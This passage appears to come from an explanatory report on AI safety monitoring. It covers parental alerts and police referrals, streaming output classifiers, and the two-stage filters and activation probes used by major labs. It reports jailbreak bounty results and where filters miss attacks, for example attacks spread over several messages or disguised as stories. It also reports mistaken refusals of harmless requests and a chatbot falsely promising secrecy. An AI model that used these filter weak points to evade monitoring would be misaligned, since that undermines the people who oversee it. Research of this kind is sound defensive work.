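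The three-hour rule is itself a gap for families, since a parent who links the accounts because of a worrying evening could reasonably expect protection that same night. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026), for *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who take the announcements at face value will believe the chatbot tells them when their child is in trouble.

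The tests do not show what caused the three-day delay. The software may have needed more messages before it flagged the account, or a reviewer may have taken days to reach the flag. These problems need different remedies, and only OpenAI has the timestamps that would distinguish them. Common Sense Media reports that with some mental health apps designed for teenagers, a parent received a phone call within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. A fast response is therefore possible, though an app with far fewer users than ChatGPT has fewer flags to sort.

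Even an alert that arrives on time can be hard to use. The two alerts that came after the launch did not give the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell how recent the danger was. Neither alert was repeated, although the testers kept writing about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

The system does not cover some teenagers. Alerts require a linked account, and a teenager can unlink it at any time. OpenAI tries to identify minors who registered as adults, but the testers could not trigger this detection. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. The prompts included school topics and explicit statements that the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

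Until a parent receives an alert, the chatbot's reply is the only safeguard in the conversation. On 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% before the launch to 23% after it. The share encouraging the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. For suicide and self-harm prompts alone, the share of ChatGPT's replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The underlying model may also have changed between the two rounds of testing, so the launch may not have caused these differences.

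### The Florida arrest

In October 2026, news emerged that police in Florida had arrested a woman who allegedly told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) cites local reporting that Anthropic's software flagged her chats and an employee read them. The company then judged the threat credible and informed the police. Prosecutors charged her with making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony in Florida.

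The report does not give the time between her messages, the review and the call to the police, so the case shows that such a referral can work but not how quickly. It also does not establish whether she would have attacked anyone. The public sees an arrest and no attack whether the referral prevented an attack or the person was never going to act.

According to the sheriff, the woman admitted using Claude like a "diary". Wilkins writes that she was apparently unaware that Anthropic's employees could read her chats. Someone writing in what she takes to be a diary may be venting, so her words are weaker evidence of a plan than the same words in a threat sent to a sheriff, which the sender expects someone to read. They are still some evidence, because people do write down real plans in private.

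### Whether to report users earlier

The Tumbler Ridge case is the best argument for referring users to the police before a threat is imminent. A company sees only what a user types, but police may also know of earlier violence, access to weapons or a complaint from a neighbour, which could make an ambiguous chat look serious. An early report also leaves time for something milder than an arrest, such as a visit with a mental health worker. Banning a user without a referral may make things worse, because the company can no longer monitor the account and nobody else has been informed.

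The main practical objection to reporting users to the police is the risk of error, because very few people who write about violence commit it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that staff find 10,000 accounts a year worrying, that ten of those users will later attack someone, and that police stop half of the attackers a company reports. A strict rule that reports 200 accounts, including four of the ten attackers, would prevent two attacks. A loose rule that reports all 10,000 would prevent five. The loose rule would prevent three more attacks but also report another 9,794 people who were never going to attack anyone, or about 3,300 for each extra attack prevented.

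Whether that is too many depends largely on what happens after a report. If an officer spends a few minutes checking records and closes the file, many people would accept the tradeoff. If armed officers go to each home, some visits will cause harm, particularly to people in a mental health crisis. The companies choose how many reports to make but have little control over how the police respond, and a reporting rule that is reasonable in one country may be dangerous in another.

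Scanning conversations would raise privacy objections even if reviewers never made a mistake. A company has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few users who plan violence, and staff read some that turn out to be harmless. Many users confide in chatbots. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told an invented teenager that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were switched on for the account. A company that scans conversations should at least make sure its chatbot does not promise secrecy.

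Clearer warnings would make the practice fairer but might also change what people write. Someone with violent or suicidal thoughts who expects a police visit may stop mentioning them, and the chatbot then can't direct that person to help. Others may move to a service with weaker monitoring, as Wilkins suggests when he points to the near-endless choice of chatbots. Nobody has published a measurement of either effect in these cases. Referrals could deter disclosure enough to cancel some of their benefit, but the use of the word "diary" in one arrest is not enough evidence that they do.

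The law gives companies little settled guidance. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in October 2026, accusing it of failing to discourage violence and suicide, among other things, as Bernard and Hendrix explain. A company that misses an attacker can face lawsuits and government inquiries, while a harmless person whom officers question has much less power to hold the company accountable for its mistake. This imbalance gives companies a reason to report more people, whether or not the extra reports prevent violence.

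A company can also contact someone other than the police. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a trusted-contact feature, which the user agrees to in advance. It suits someone at risk of suicide better than a police referral does, but it is a poor fit for planned violence, because the contact may be the intended victim or may warn the user. The choice of contact matters even for self-harm. One of the invented teenagers in Common Sense Media's tests lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him.

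## Classifiers that read a reply while it is being written

A streaming classifier judges a reply as its tokens appear and can cut it off partway through, whereas reviewers and the police can act only after the user has read the reply. The classifier works in milliseconds and needs no staff, but it has to decide on less text than a reviewer would have.

### Why an unfinished reply is harder to judge

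The beginning of a reply is often ambiguous. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reply containing the phrase "how to overdose", which a classifier may stop at the word "overdose" even though the reply is about preventing one. A classifier can also miss a harmful reply that begins harmlessly. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) quotes a reply that first calls poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, then continues with "However" and a step-by-step guide to it. A classifier that had seen only the first sentence would have no reason to stop the reply.

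Most classifiers are also trained on complete replies, so partial replies differ from their training data. Li and colleagues trained several classifiers on whole replies, then ran them on the growing text, one token at a time. The largest had 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It correctly passed 93% of harmless replies when given the whole text, but only 63% when run token by token. It still caught nearly all the harmful replies, so the main effect was many more false positives. For ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier, the share of harmless replies passed fell only from 97% to 91%.

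Checking at every token also gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless reply at each token, and a single flag stops the reply. If these errors were independent, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token replies. Neighbouring tokens share almost all their context, so errors cluster and the actual figure would be lower. Even so, a streaming classifier needs a much lower error rate per check than one that checks each reply once.

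Good training labels are scarce too. Most publicly available safety datasets record only whether the whole reply is harmful. Developers can copy that label to every token, but *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this marks harmless openings as unsafe. If a reply opens with "Sure, I can help" and later explains how to break into an email account, the classifier learns to treat the opening as harmful.

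### Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues dealt with the shortage by labelling individual words. Their dataset, FineHarm, contains about 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies, and 44% of the replies are harmful. Many replies come from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset. The researchers generated more harmful replies with a language model that lacked the usual safety restrictions, and labelled them by a majority vote of three moderation tools.

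To label the words, they first had a language model split each reply into sentences and mark each sentence as harmful or harmless. They discarded replies whose sentence labels contradicted the label for the whole reply, such as a harmful reply with no harmful sentences. In each harmful sentence, they labelled words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, as harmful. They labelled words such as "the" and "of" as harmless, along with every word in the harmless sentences. Each token took the label of the word it belonged to.

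This rule is crude. If instructions for a bomb include "Mix the powder in a kitchen bowl", both "kitchen" and "bowl" count as harmful. The researchers had tried two subtler methods, including one in which GPT-4o-mini deleted as few words as possible to make a reply harmless, but a classifier trained on the cruder labels performed better. Even with this rule, only about a third of the words in harmful replies are labelled harmful, so a developer who marked every token as harmful would create many wrong labels.

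The classifier itself, Streaming Content Monitor, is a small language model with two added scorers. The token scorer uses the prompt and the reply so far to estimate whether the latest token is harmful. The whole-reply scorer judges the reply once it is complete. Training corrects the errors of both scorers and also penalises disagreement between them. If the whole-reply scorer finds harm, at least one token should have a high score. With *h* as the whole-reply score and *m* as the highest token score, the penalty is:

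−log(1 − h + h × m)

When *h* is 0.9, the penalty is 1.27 if the highest token score is 0.2, but 0.05 if that score is 0.95. The penalty trains the token scorer to use early signs of how a reply will turn out. Developers remove the whole-reply scorer after training because there is no complete reply to score during generation. Training without the penalty lowered performance at all three model sizes, most at 1.5 billion parameters.

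Software counts the tokens that the classifier scores above a threshold and stops the reply when the count reaches a set number, *k*. These tokens need not be consecutive. As Li and colleagues raised *k* from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They chose four. Because the count never resets, a long harmless reply has more chances to reach four than a short one. A company could reduce this problem by counting only recent tokens.

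Li and colleagues report their results as F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The example classifier from the first section, with a precision of 53% and a recall of 80%, has an F1 of 0.64. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding harmful replies and one for recognising harmless ones. The same classifier scores 0.99 on harmless replies, so its macro F1 is 0.82. Macro F1 can therefore look good even when a classifier is mediocre at finding rare harm.

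Streaming Content Monitor reached a macro F1 of 0.956 to 0.979, depending on its size, compared with 0.982 for the best whole-reply classifier in the comparison. It stopped harmful replies after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. In a 500-token reply written at 50 tokens a second, 18% is 90 tokens, or just under two seconds of text. The classifier still has to read harmless replies to the end.

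### How Qwen3Guard marks where text becomes unsafe

Qwen (2025), the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, labels the point at which a reply turns harmful rather than individual words. Its streaming classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, rates every token as safe, controversial or unsafe. In strict mode, controversial tokens count as unsafe.

To create the training labels, Qwen takes a reply already labelled unsafe and cuts it off after each token. Several language models continue the reply from each cut, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, a classifier that reads whole replies, judges the completed versions. A token becomes a candidate if the classifier judges at least 85% of the versions continued from that token unsafe or controversial. Qwen chose 85% because it agreed well with human labels in early experiments.

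The continuations can make the risk look greater than it is, since some models drift into harmful text even after a harmless opening. A large language model therefore checks each candidate using only the text so far, and is instructed not to guess what comes next. The first token to pass both tests marks the boundary. Qwen labels all earlier tokens safe and gives that token and all later ones the whole reply's harmful label.

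The classifier flags a reply only after it rates two consecutive tokens unsafe or controversial, so one odd score cannot trigger a stop. Qwen tested the timing on 813 harmful replies in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The classifier first flagged the reply within that sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Replies that included the model's reasoning were harder, because reasoning is long and loosely structured. In those replies, the classifier detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

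### StreamGuard and the harm still to come

Qwen's method labels a passage unsafe only once the text itself has become unsafe. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that a classifier should react to where the text is heading. Their example is the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so Qwen's second test may pass it, but most continuations would be harmful. Their classifier, StreamGuard, which they introduced in April 2026, estimates the expected harm of the finished reply:

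V(x, y≤t) = E[ O(x, y≤t ‖ ỹ) ], with ỹ drawn from q(· | x, y≤t)

- *x* is the user's prompt.
- *y≤t* is the reply so far, from its first token to token number *t*.
- *ỹ* is one possible continuation, from the next token to the end.
- *q* gives the probability of each continuation, given the prompt and the reply so far.
- ‖ joins the reply so far to the continuation.
- *O* is a judge that scores the completed reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).
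- *E* is the average over all possible continuations, weighted by their probability.
- *V* is the result, the expected harm.

Nobody can list every possible continuation, so the researchers sample some and average their scores. Suppose a user asks how people get into locked cars, and the reply so far is "The quickest way into a locked car is to". Four sampled continuations might look like this, with invented scores:

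| Continuation | Judge's score |
|---|---|
| Call a locksmith and show proof of ownership | 0.0 |
| Fetch the spare key | 0.0 |
| Ask a roadside crew to open the door with an inflatable wedge | 0.3 |
| Force the door quietly and drive off before the owner returns | 0.9 |

The average is (0.0 + 0.0 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.30, which becomes the training target for this opening. Training adjusts StreamGuard until its score for the opening is close to 0.30. That is below its default threshold of 0.5, so the reply should continue.

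Suppose the reply goes on to recommend a car whose owner has just walked away. Four new continuations might score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, which average to a target of 0.70, and StreamGuard learns to flag the text at this point. If the judge found three of the four continuations unsafe, Qwen's labels would still mark the text as safe, because 75% is below the required 85%.

Four samples give only a rough estimate. If 30% of continuations are harmful and the judge scores each as either 0 or 1, the standard error is 0.23 with four samples and 0.11 with sixteen. Kavumba and colleagues used sixteen, four from each of four language models, with Qwen3Guard-Gen as the judge. StreamGuard may therefore repeat Qwen3Guard-Gen's mistakes about what counts as harmful. Sampling takes place only during training. In use, StreamGuard produces its score directly in 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds, less than the 20 milliseconds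 per token taken by a model writing 50 tokens a second.

Training the classifier on the highest of the sixteen scores, rather than their average, made it more cautious. It missed fewer harmful replies (3.8% instead of 4.9%) but flagged more harmless ones (6.8% instead of 4.5%) on a test of replies that look dangerous.

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode. They tested timing on Qwen's 813 harmful replies, counting a classifier as on time if it reacted before the end of the first unsafe sentence. They tested for false positives on XSTest, which includes harmless replies with alarming vocabulary.

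| Result | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8 billion parameters | StreamGuard, 8 billion | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6 billion | StreamGuard, 0.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies caught on time | 89.9% | 92.6% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Caught late | 2.2% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Missed | 7.9% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.7% |
| Harmless XSTest replies flagged | 4.6% | 4.5% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
| Average F1 on six benchmarks | 0.804 | 0.819 | 0.788 | 0.794 |

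At the larger size, StreamGuard missed about 40 of the 813 replies and Qwen3Guard-Stream missed about 64. The XSTest row matters just as much, because a classifier that stopped every reply would have missed none. StreamGuard did not get its lower miss rate by flagging more of the harmless replies in XSTest.

Comparing the two smaller classifiers gives better evidence that forecasting helps, because both start from Qwen3 language models of the same size, whereas the larger StreamGuard starts from Llama 3. The smaller StreamGuard had half the miss rate of the smaller Qwen classifier and almost the same rate of false positives. The two teams used different training data, so forecasting may not account for the whole gain.

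### Benchmark replies and real traffic

The prompt may partly explain why both systems detect harm early. In FineHarm, 99% of the harmful replies answer harmful prompts, and the classifier sees the prompt before the reply begins. A rule that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt, without reading the reply, would score a macro F1 of 0.78. The classifier then mostly has to distinguish refusals from compliance, and the first few words are often enough to do that. In Qwen's timing test, the first unsafe sentence is the opening sentence in 91% of cases. Neither test provides much evidence about innocent prompts whose replies turn harmful after several paragraphs.

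Harm is also far rarer in real traffic than in FineHarm. The 7-billion-parameter version of Streaming Content Monitor wrongly stopped 2.3% of harmless replies. If a service produced a million replies, 1,000 of them harmful, the classifier would stop about 970 harmful replies and 22,800 harmless ones at the benchmark rates. Only 4% of the replies it stopped would be harmful, compared with 97% on FineHarm.

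That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because over a third of the harmless replies in FineHarm answer harmful prompts and are harder to judge than ordinary replies such as recipes or cover letters. Even if the false positive rate were ten times lower in ordinary use, about 70% of the stopped replies would still be harmless. The 0.1% limit on refusals that Cunningham and colleagues set with real conversations is a more useful starting point for a company than a balanced benchmark.

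Results also vary widely between benchmarks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream on five of them:

| Benchmark | Harmful replies caught within two sentences | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 92% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 90% | 3.8% |
| BeaverTails | 77% | 10.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 53% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 37% | 12.6% |

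Yu and colleagues count sentences from the start of the reply, not from the first harmful sentence. Some slow detections may therefore be correct, especially in their own benchmark, StreamSafe, where replies include reasoning and harm can emerge gradually. This does not explain the false positive rates, which differ by a factor of four. A company cannot predict its own error rate from one published figure and would have to test the classifier on a sample of its own traffic.

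Benchmarks also differ from practice because some users deliberately disguise their requests. Wang and colleagues sent GPT-4o harmful prompts rewritten with four known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety training. When Qwen3Guard-Stream monitored the replies, 17% of the attacks succeeded against its smallest version and 24% against its largest. The largest version was more lenient, so it was also less likely to block harmless replies.

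### What a mistaken stop costs

Wang and colleagues also tested for unjustified refusals, using harmless requests that sound sensitive and GPT-5 as the judge. Users were wrongly refused on 28% of the requests with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream and 11% with the largest, or 17% in a separate comparison in the same paper. Some of these refusals may have come from GPT-4o itself, since the main comparison includes no run without a classifier. The requests were also chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would meet far fewer mistaken stops.

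Mistaken stops often affect people with a serious reason to ask. A parent who wants to know what an overdose looks like may lose the advice on when to call an ambulance. If the product streams its replies, a badly timed stop can be worse than a refusal, because the parent may see the dangerous dose but not the advice that follows it. A mistaken stop in a story about a bank robbery mostly wastes the writer's time.

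A second check can prevent many of these mistakes. When the streaming classifier in Wang and colleagues' system flags a reply, a second model predicts roughly how the reply will continue and reasons about whether the likely whole is unsafe. The reply stops only if both classify it as unsafe. In the GPT-4o test, this reduced unjustified refusals from 29% to 7%, while the share of successful jailbreaks rose only from 12.0% to 12.5%. Generation continues during the second check, so a harmful reply may run slightly longer before it stops.

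Companies have difficulty measuring how often a classifier wrongly stops a reply in their own products, because the model never wrote the rest of the reply. They could have the model finish a random sample of stopped replies without showing them to users, then ask reviewers how many were harmless.

### Tests by other researchers in 2026

Three later papers test streaming classifiers, two from June (Wang and colleagues; Yu and colleagues) and one from October (Wei and colleagues). All three include Qwen3Guard-Stream, but none includes StreamGuard or Streaming Content Monitor, so the reduction in missed replies from 7.9% to 4.9% and the macro F1 above 0.95 still come only from the developers' own tests.

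The ideas behind the two systems have more support than the exact figures. Yu and colleagues trained one version of their classifier, SentGuard, only on complete replies and another on both complete and partial replies. On WildGuardTest, the version trained on both caught 89% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 61% for the other. This supports Li and colleagues' view that a classifier needs to train on unfinished text. Wang and colleagues' second check also supports forecasting, although it makes an explicit prediction after a flag, while StreamGuard builds the forecast into every score.

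Researchers still disagree about how often a classifier should check a reply. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning, so SentGuard waits for the end of each sentence. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Stream's averages on the same benchmarks were about 70% and 9.3%. The comparison does not settle whether sentences are the better unit, because SentGuard was also trained on different data, including examples made in the same way as one of the five benchmarks. Waiting for a full sentence also means that a streaming product can display more harmful text before the check, unless it holds the sentence back.

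Wei and colleagues train a classifier without word labels or sampled continuations. They first give every token the label of the whole reply. In each later round, they use the classifier's scores from the previous round to find where the estimated risk rose, and gradually lower the targets for the tokens before that point. Labelling this way takes much less work, but a classifier that learns from its own scores may also reinforce its early mistakes. Like a probe, the classifier needs access to the model's internal activations. Wei and colleagues report that it matches or beats the best existing safeguards.

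All of these classifiers estimate probabilities, so none can guarantee that a particular kind of text will never appear. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter that can enforce a narrow set of written rules exactly, even when the forbidden text arrives in pieces. But the filter cannot detect paraphrases, so a company that wants to block dangerous instructions in any wording still needs a learned classifier and has to accept some errors.

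## Two-stage filters in deployed systems

A company that runs a streaming classifier on every reply pays for millions of checks a day, nearly all on harmless text. Anthropic and OpenAI lower that cost by screening all traffic with a cheap filter and sending only suspicious exchanges (a user's prompt together with the model's reply) to a stronger, more expensive one. Google DeepMind has tested the same arrangement for Gemini.

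### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic started without a low-compute stage. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules listing what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining the properties of household chemicals. The harmless list keeps the classifiers from treating all chemistry as dangerous.

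A language model without refusal training then wrote prompts and replies for each category. Software produced more examples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreaks. Anthropic could therefore adapt the classifiers to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new examples, without first collecting real conversations about it.

One product used two classifiers, one to read the prompt and one to estimate, at every token, how likely the whole reply was to be harmful. The product stopped the reply when this score crossed a threshold. StreamGuard makes a similar prediction but learns to do so from sampled continuations.

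Anthropic tested two versions. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on nearly every dangerous question in a field. About 183 of them actively took part. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had submitted a technique that got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could not have offered it to customers.

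The second version used smaller classifiers, covered only chemical weapons and was tested against automated attacks instead of human ones. It blocked more than 95% of these attacks, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the wider range of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. Covering more kinds of harm seems to have made false positives more common.

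How quickly a streaming filter can stop a reply depends on the software that acts on its flags. One submitted attack on the prototype looked like a complete success until Anthropic found a fault in that software. The classifier had flagged the reply, but the product kept sending text for up to 128 more tokens, or about two and a half seconds at 50 tokens a second.

### Why the second version reads prompt and reply together

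In the first design, the output classifier checked the reply without the question. The reply "Double the amount and wait an hour" is ordinary after a question about bread dough but alarming after one about a toxin. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit this separation to get past both classifiers with text that looked harmless in isolation.

An exchange classifier, which reads the reply alongside the prompt, replaced the pair. It can also catch a disguised request after the model starts answering, because the answer often reveals what the user was asking for. Checking took about 50% more compute, since a larger classifier now had to read the replies.

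To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to attack each one using eight questions about weapons. It counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one technique got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000.

The rate fell by more than half, but the lower rate is based on only two cases. At the older design's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four cases on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. The comparison is therefore weak evidence until it includes later tests.

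### What a cheap first stage saves

The average cost of checking an exchange with two stages is:

average cost = cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

Suppose a product handles 10 million exchanges a day and the stronger classifier costs $1 per 1,000 exchanges. Both figures are invented, but the shares and relative costs below come from Cunningham and colleagues.

| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total per day |
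|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger classifier reads everything | None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Smaller classifier first, at a third of the cost, passing on 10% | $3,333 | $1,000 | $4,333 |
| Probe first, passing on 5.5% | Almost nothing | $550 | $550 |

When the first stage is a smaller classifier, it accounts for 77% of the total computation, so making the second stage more efficient would barely help. A probe, which reuses the main model's activations, removes most of the first stage's computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

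The table shows that adding a probe cut compute 18-fold. The full system cut it about 40-fold compared with Anthropic's original exchange classifier, because Anthropic also moved to a newer classifier model and more efficient software.

Once a probe does the screening, nearly the whole cost depends on the share of exchanges it sends to the second stage. If that share rose from 5.5% to 20%, the daily bill in the example would go from $550 to $2,000. The extra exchanges would not necessarily be refused, since the stronger classifier in the second stage could still clear them. A company can therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept many false positives. The second stage cannot correct false negatives, because it never sees the exchanges that the probe does not flag.

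Like many other streaming classifiers, the probe was trained on examples with only one label for the whole exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each token by an amount that grows exponentially with the probe's raw score for it. A token that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. A harmless, low-scoring opening to a harmful exchange therefore has almost no influence on training, and the probe can keep rating it harmless. In harmless exchanges, the same rule puts most of the weight on the tokens that came closest to causing a false alarm.

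During training, the probe's scores were also averaged over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word could not trigger a flag. In use, the probe keeps a running average instead, which takes less memory.

For each exchange that reaches the second stage, the software combines the raw scores from the probe and the stronger classifier, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The combination worked better than either one alone because they tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two text classifiers helped less because they agreed more often.

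### Remaining failures and refusals

Anthropic built the final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a technique that got the guarded model to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

| Design | Computing cost, older design = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
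|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier first | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Together, the three designs that read the prompt with the reply had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the older design's rate. This combined result is stronger evidence than any single row that reading the prompt and reply together helps. However, Anthropic also changed the guarded model, some of the questions and the payment rules between rounds, so the filter design may not explain the whole difference.

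The largest improvement is in cost. Sharma and colleagues measured that the older design adds about 24% to the cost of running a model, and 3.5% of that is less than 1%. This is only a rough estimate because the main models differ, but an expense that small is much easier to justify on every conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues contrast their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025. The fall is much smaller when measured against their own rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073%. The probe-first system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it. Its 0.05% rate, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false positive rate should be lower.

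The average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused. In tests of the classifiers on their own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A chemistry student is therefore more likely to trigger the filter than someone asking for a recipe.

Paid testers may also miss what more determined attackers find. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version that runs a smaller classifier first, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Ball and Gluch (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient outside filter can catch every harmful prompt for some language models.

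### OpenAI's filters for biology and cybersecurity

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage sorts conversations by topic. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), fast classifiers check every conversation for content related to biology and chemistry or to cybersecurity. If any classifier flags a message, the message goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to compare the reply with a detailed list of threats and block replies in the high-risk categories.

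A topic is probably easier to recognise than harmful intent, so this first stage should be harder to evade. It also passes on a lot of harmless material, such as biology homework. The amount of compute OpenAI's second stage uses therefore depends on how much its users talk about these subjects, while Anthropic's depends on how many exchanges look harmful. Cybersecurity is likely to take more compute because it overlaps with ordinary programming.

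For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's activations. When they detect signs that harmful text may be coming, the product pauses the stream while a separate check runs. The product then blocks the reply or lets it continue, so a false alarm from the classifiers briefly delays the reply.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested how well OpenAI's Astra and its safeguards together separate dangerous biology requests from harmless ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, up from 1%.

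The test counts the model's own refusals together with blocks by the filters, so it cannot show how much the two stages contributed. Some of the answers may also not have given dangerous help. When SecureBio tested the earlier model, it noted that the answers varied considerably in risk.

OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find. Its automated searches found new ones that got the model to help with attacking software, and OpenAI added countermeasures. Four outside companies then looked for jailbreaks that defeated the safeguards without making the model less capable, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria.

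### Probes for Gemini and other models

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied requests for help with cyberattacks. Their filter reads the user's prompt, so it can act before the reply begins but cannot detect a reply that turns harmful later. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes in publicly available versions of Gemini.

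Their two-stage design relies more on the probe than Anthropic's does. It accepts prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a language model such as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a slightly lower error rate than using Flash for all of them, although the margins of error were wide.

One such combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. By the formula above, passing on 8% of prompts should reduce the cost only to about a twelfth. Prompt length probably explains the difference. Some test prompts contain around 900,000 tokens and cost far more to check than a short question, so the saving depends on which prompts the probe passes on as well as how many.

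The simplest probes also failed on very long prompts because they averaged their scores over the whole prompt, and a few harmful lines barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands of tokens. One such probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues instead scored windows of ten tokens and kept the highest score, which reduced the misses to 3%. Training an existing design on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

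| Test | Chosen probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks that a model had rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

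Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Flash at far lower cost. Their overall error scores are close, at 2.6% for this probe and 2.0% for Flash. The score counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are so rare in real traffic. The weighting is sensible for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but it makes the probe's high miss rates in the last two rows easy to overlook. Kramár and colleagues also conclude that their methods do little against attackers who keep adapting.

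Results from a newer probe suggest that a second stage may not always be more accurate than the first. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built the probe for Beam, a Reflection AI model. It keeps a running memory of the conversation and has about 350,000 adjustable numbers. They trained it on more than a million labelled passages, so it could learn that a harmful request followed by a refusal is no longer dangerous. It detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%.

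Those detection rates allow false alarms on up to 5% of harmless conversations that were chosen to be difficult. A company could accept that rate if each alarm led to a second check, but 5% would be far too many to block. In a replay of attacks on Beam, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, but an attack counted as blocked even if the probe flagged it only at the end of the reply.

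### Which harms these filters cover

| System | First stage | Second stage | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers++ on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Probe | Classifier that reads prompt and reply | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
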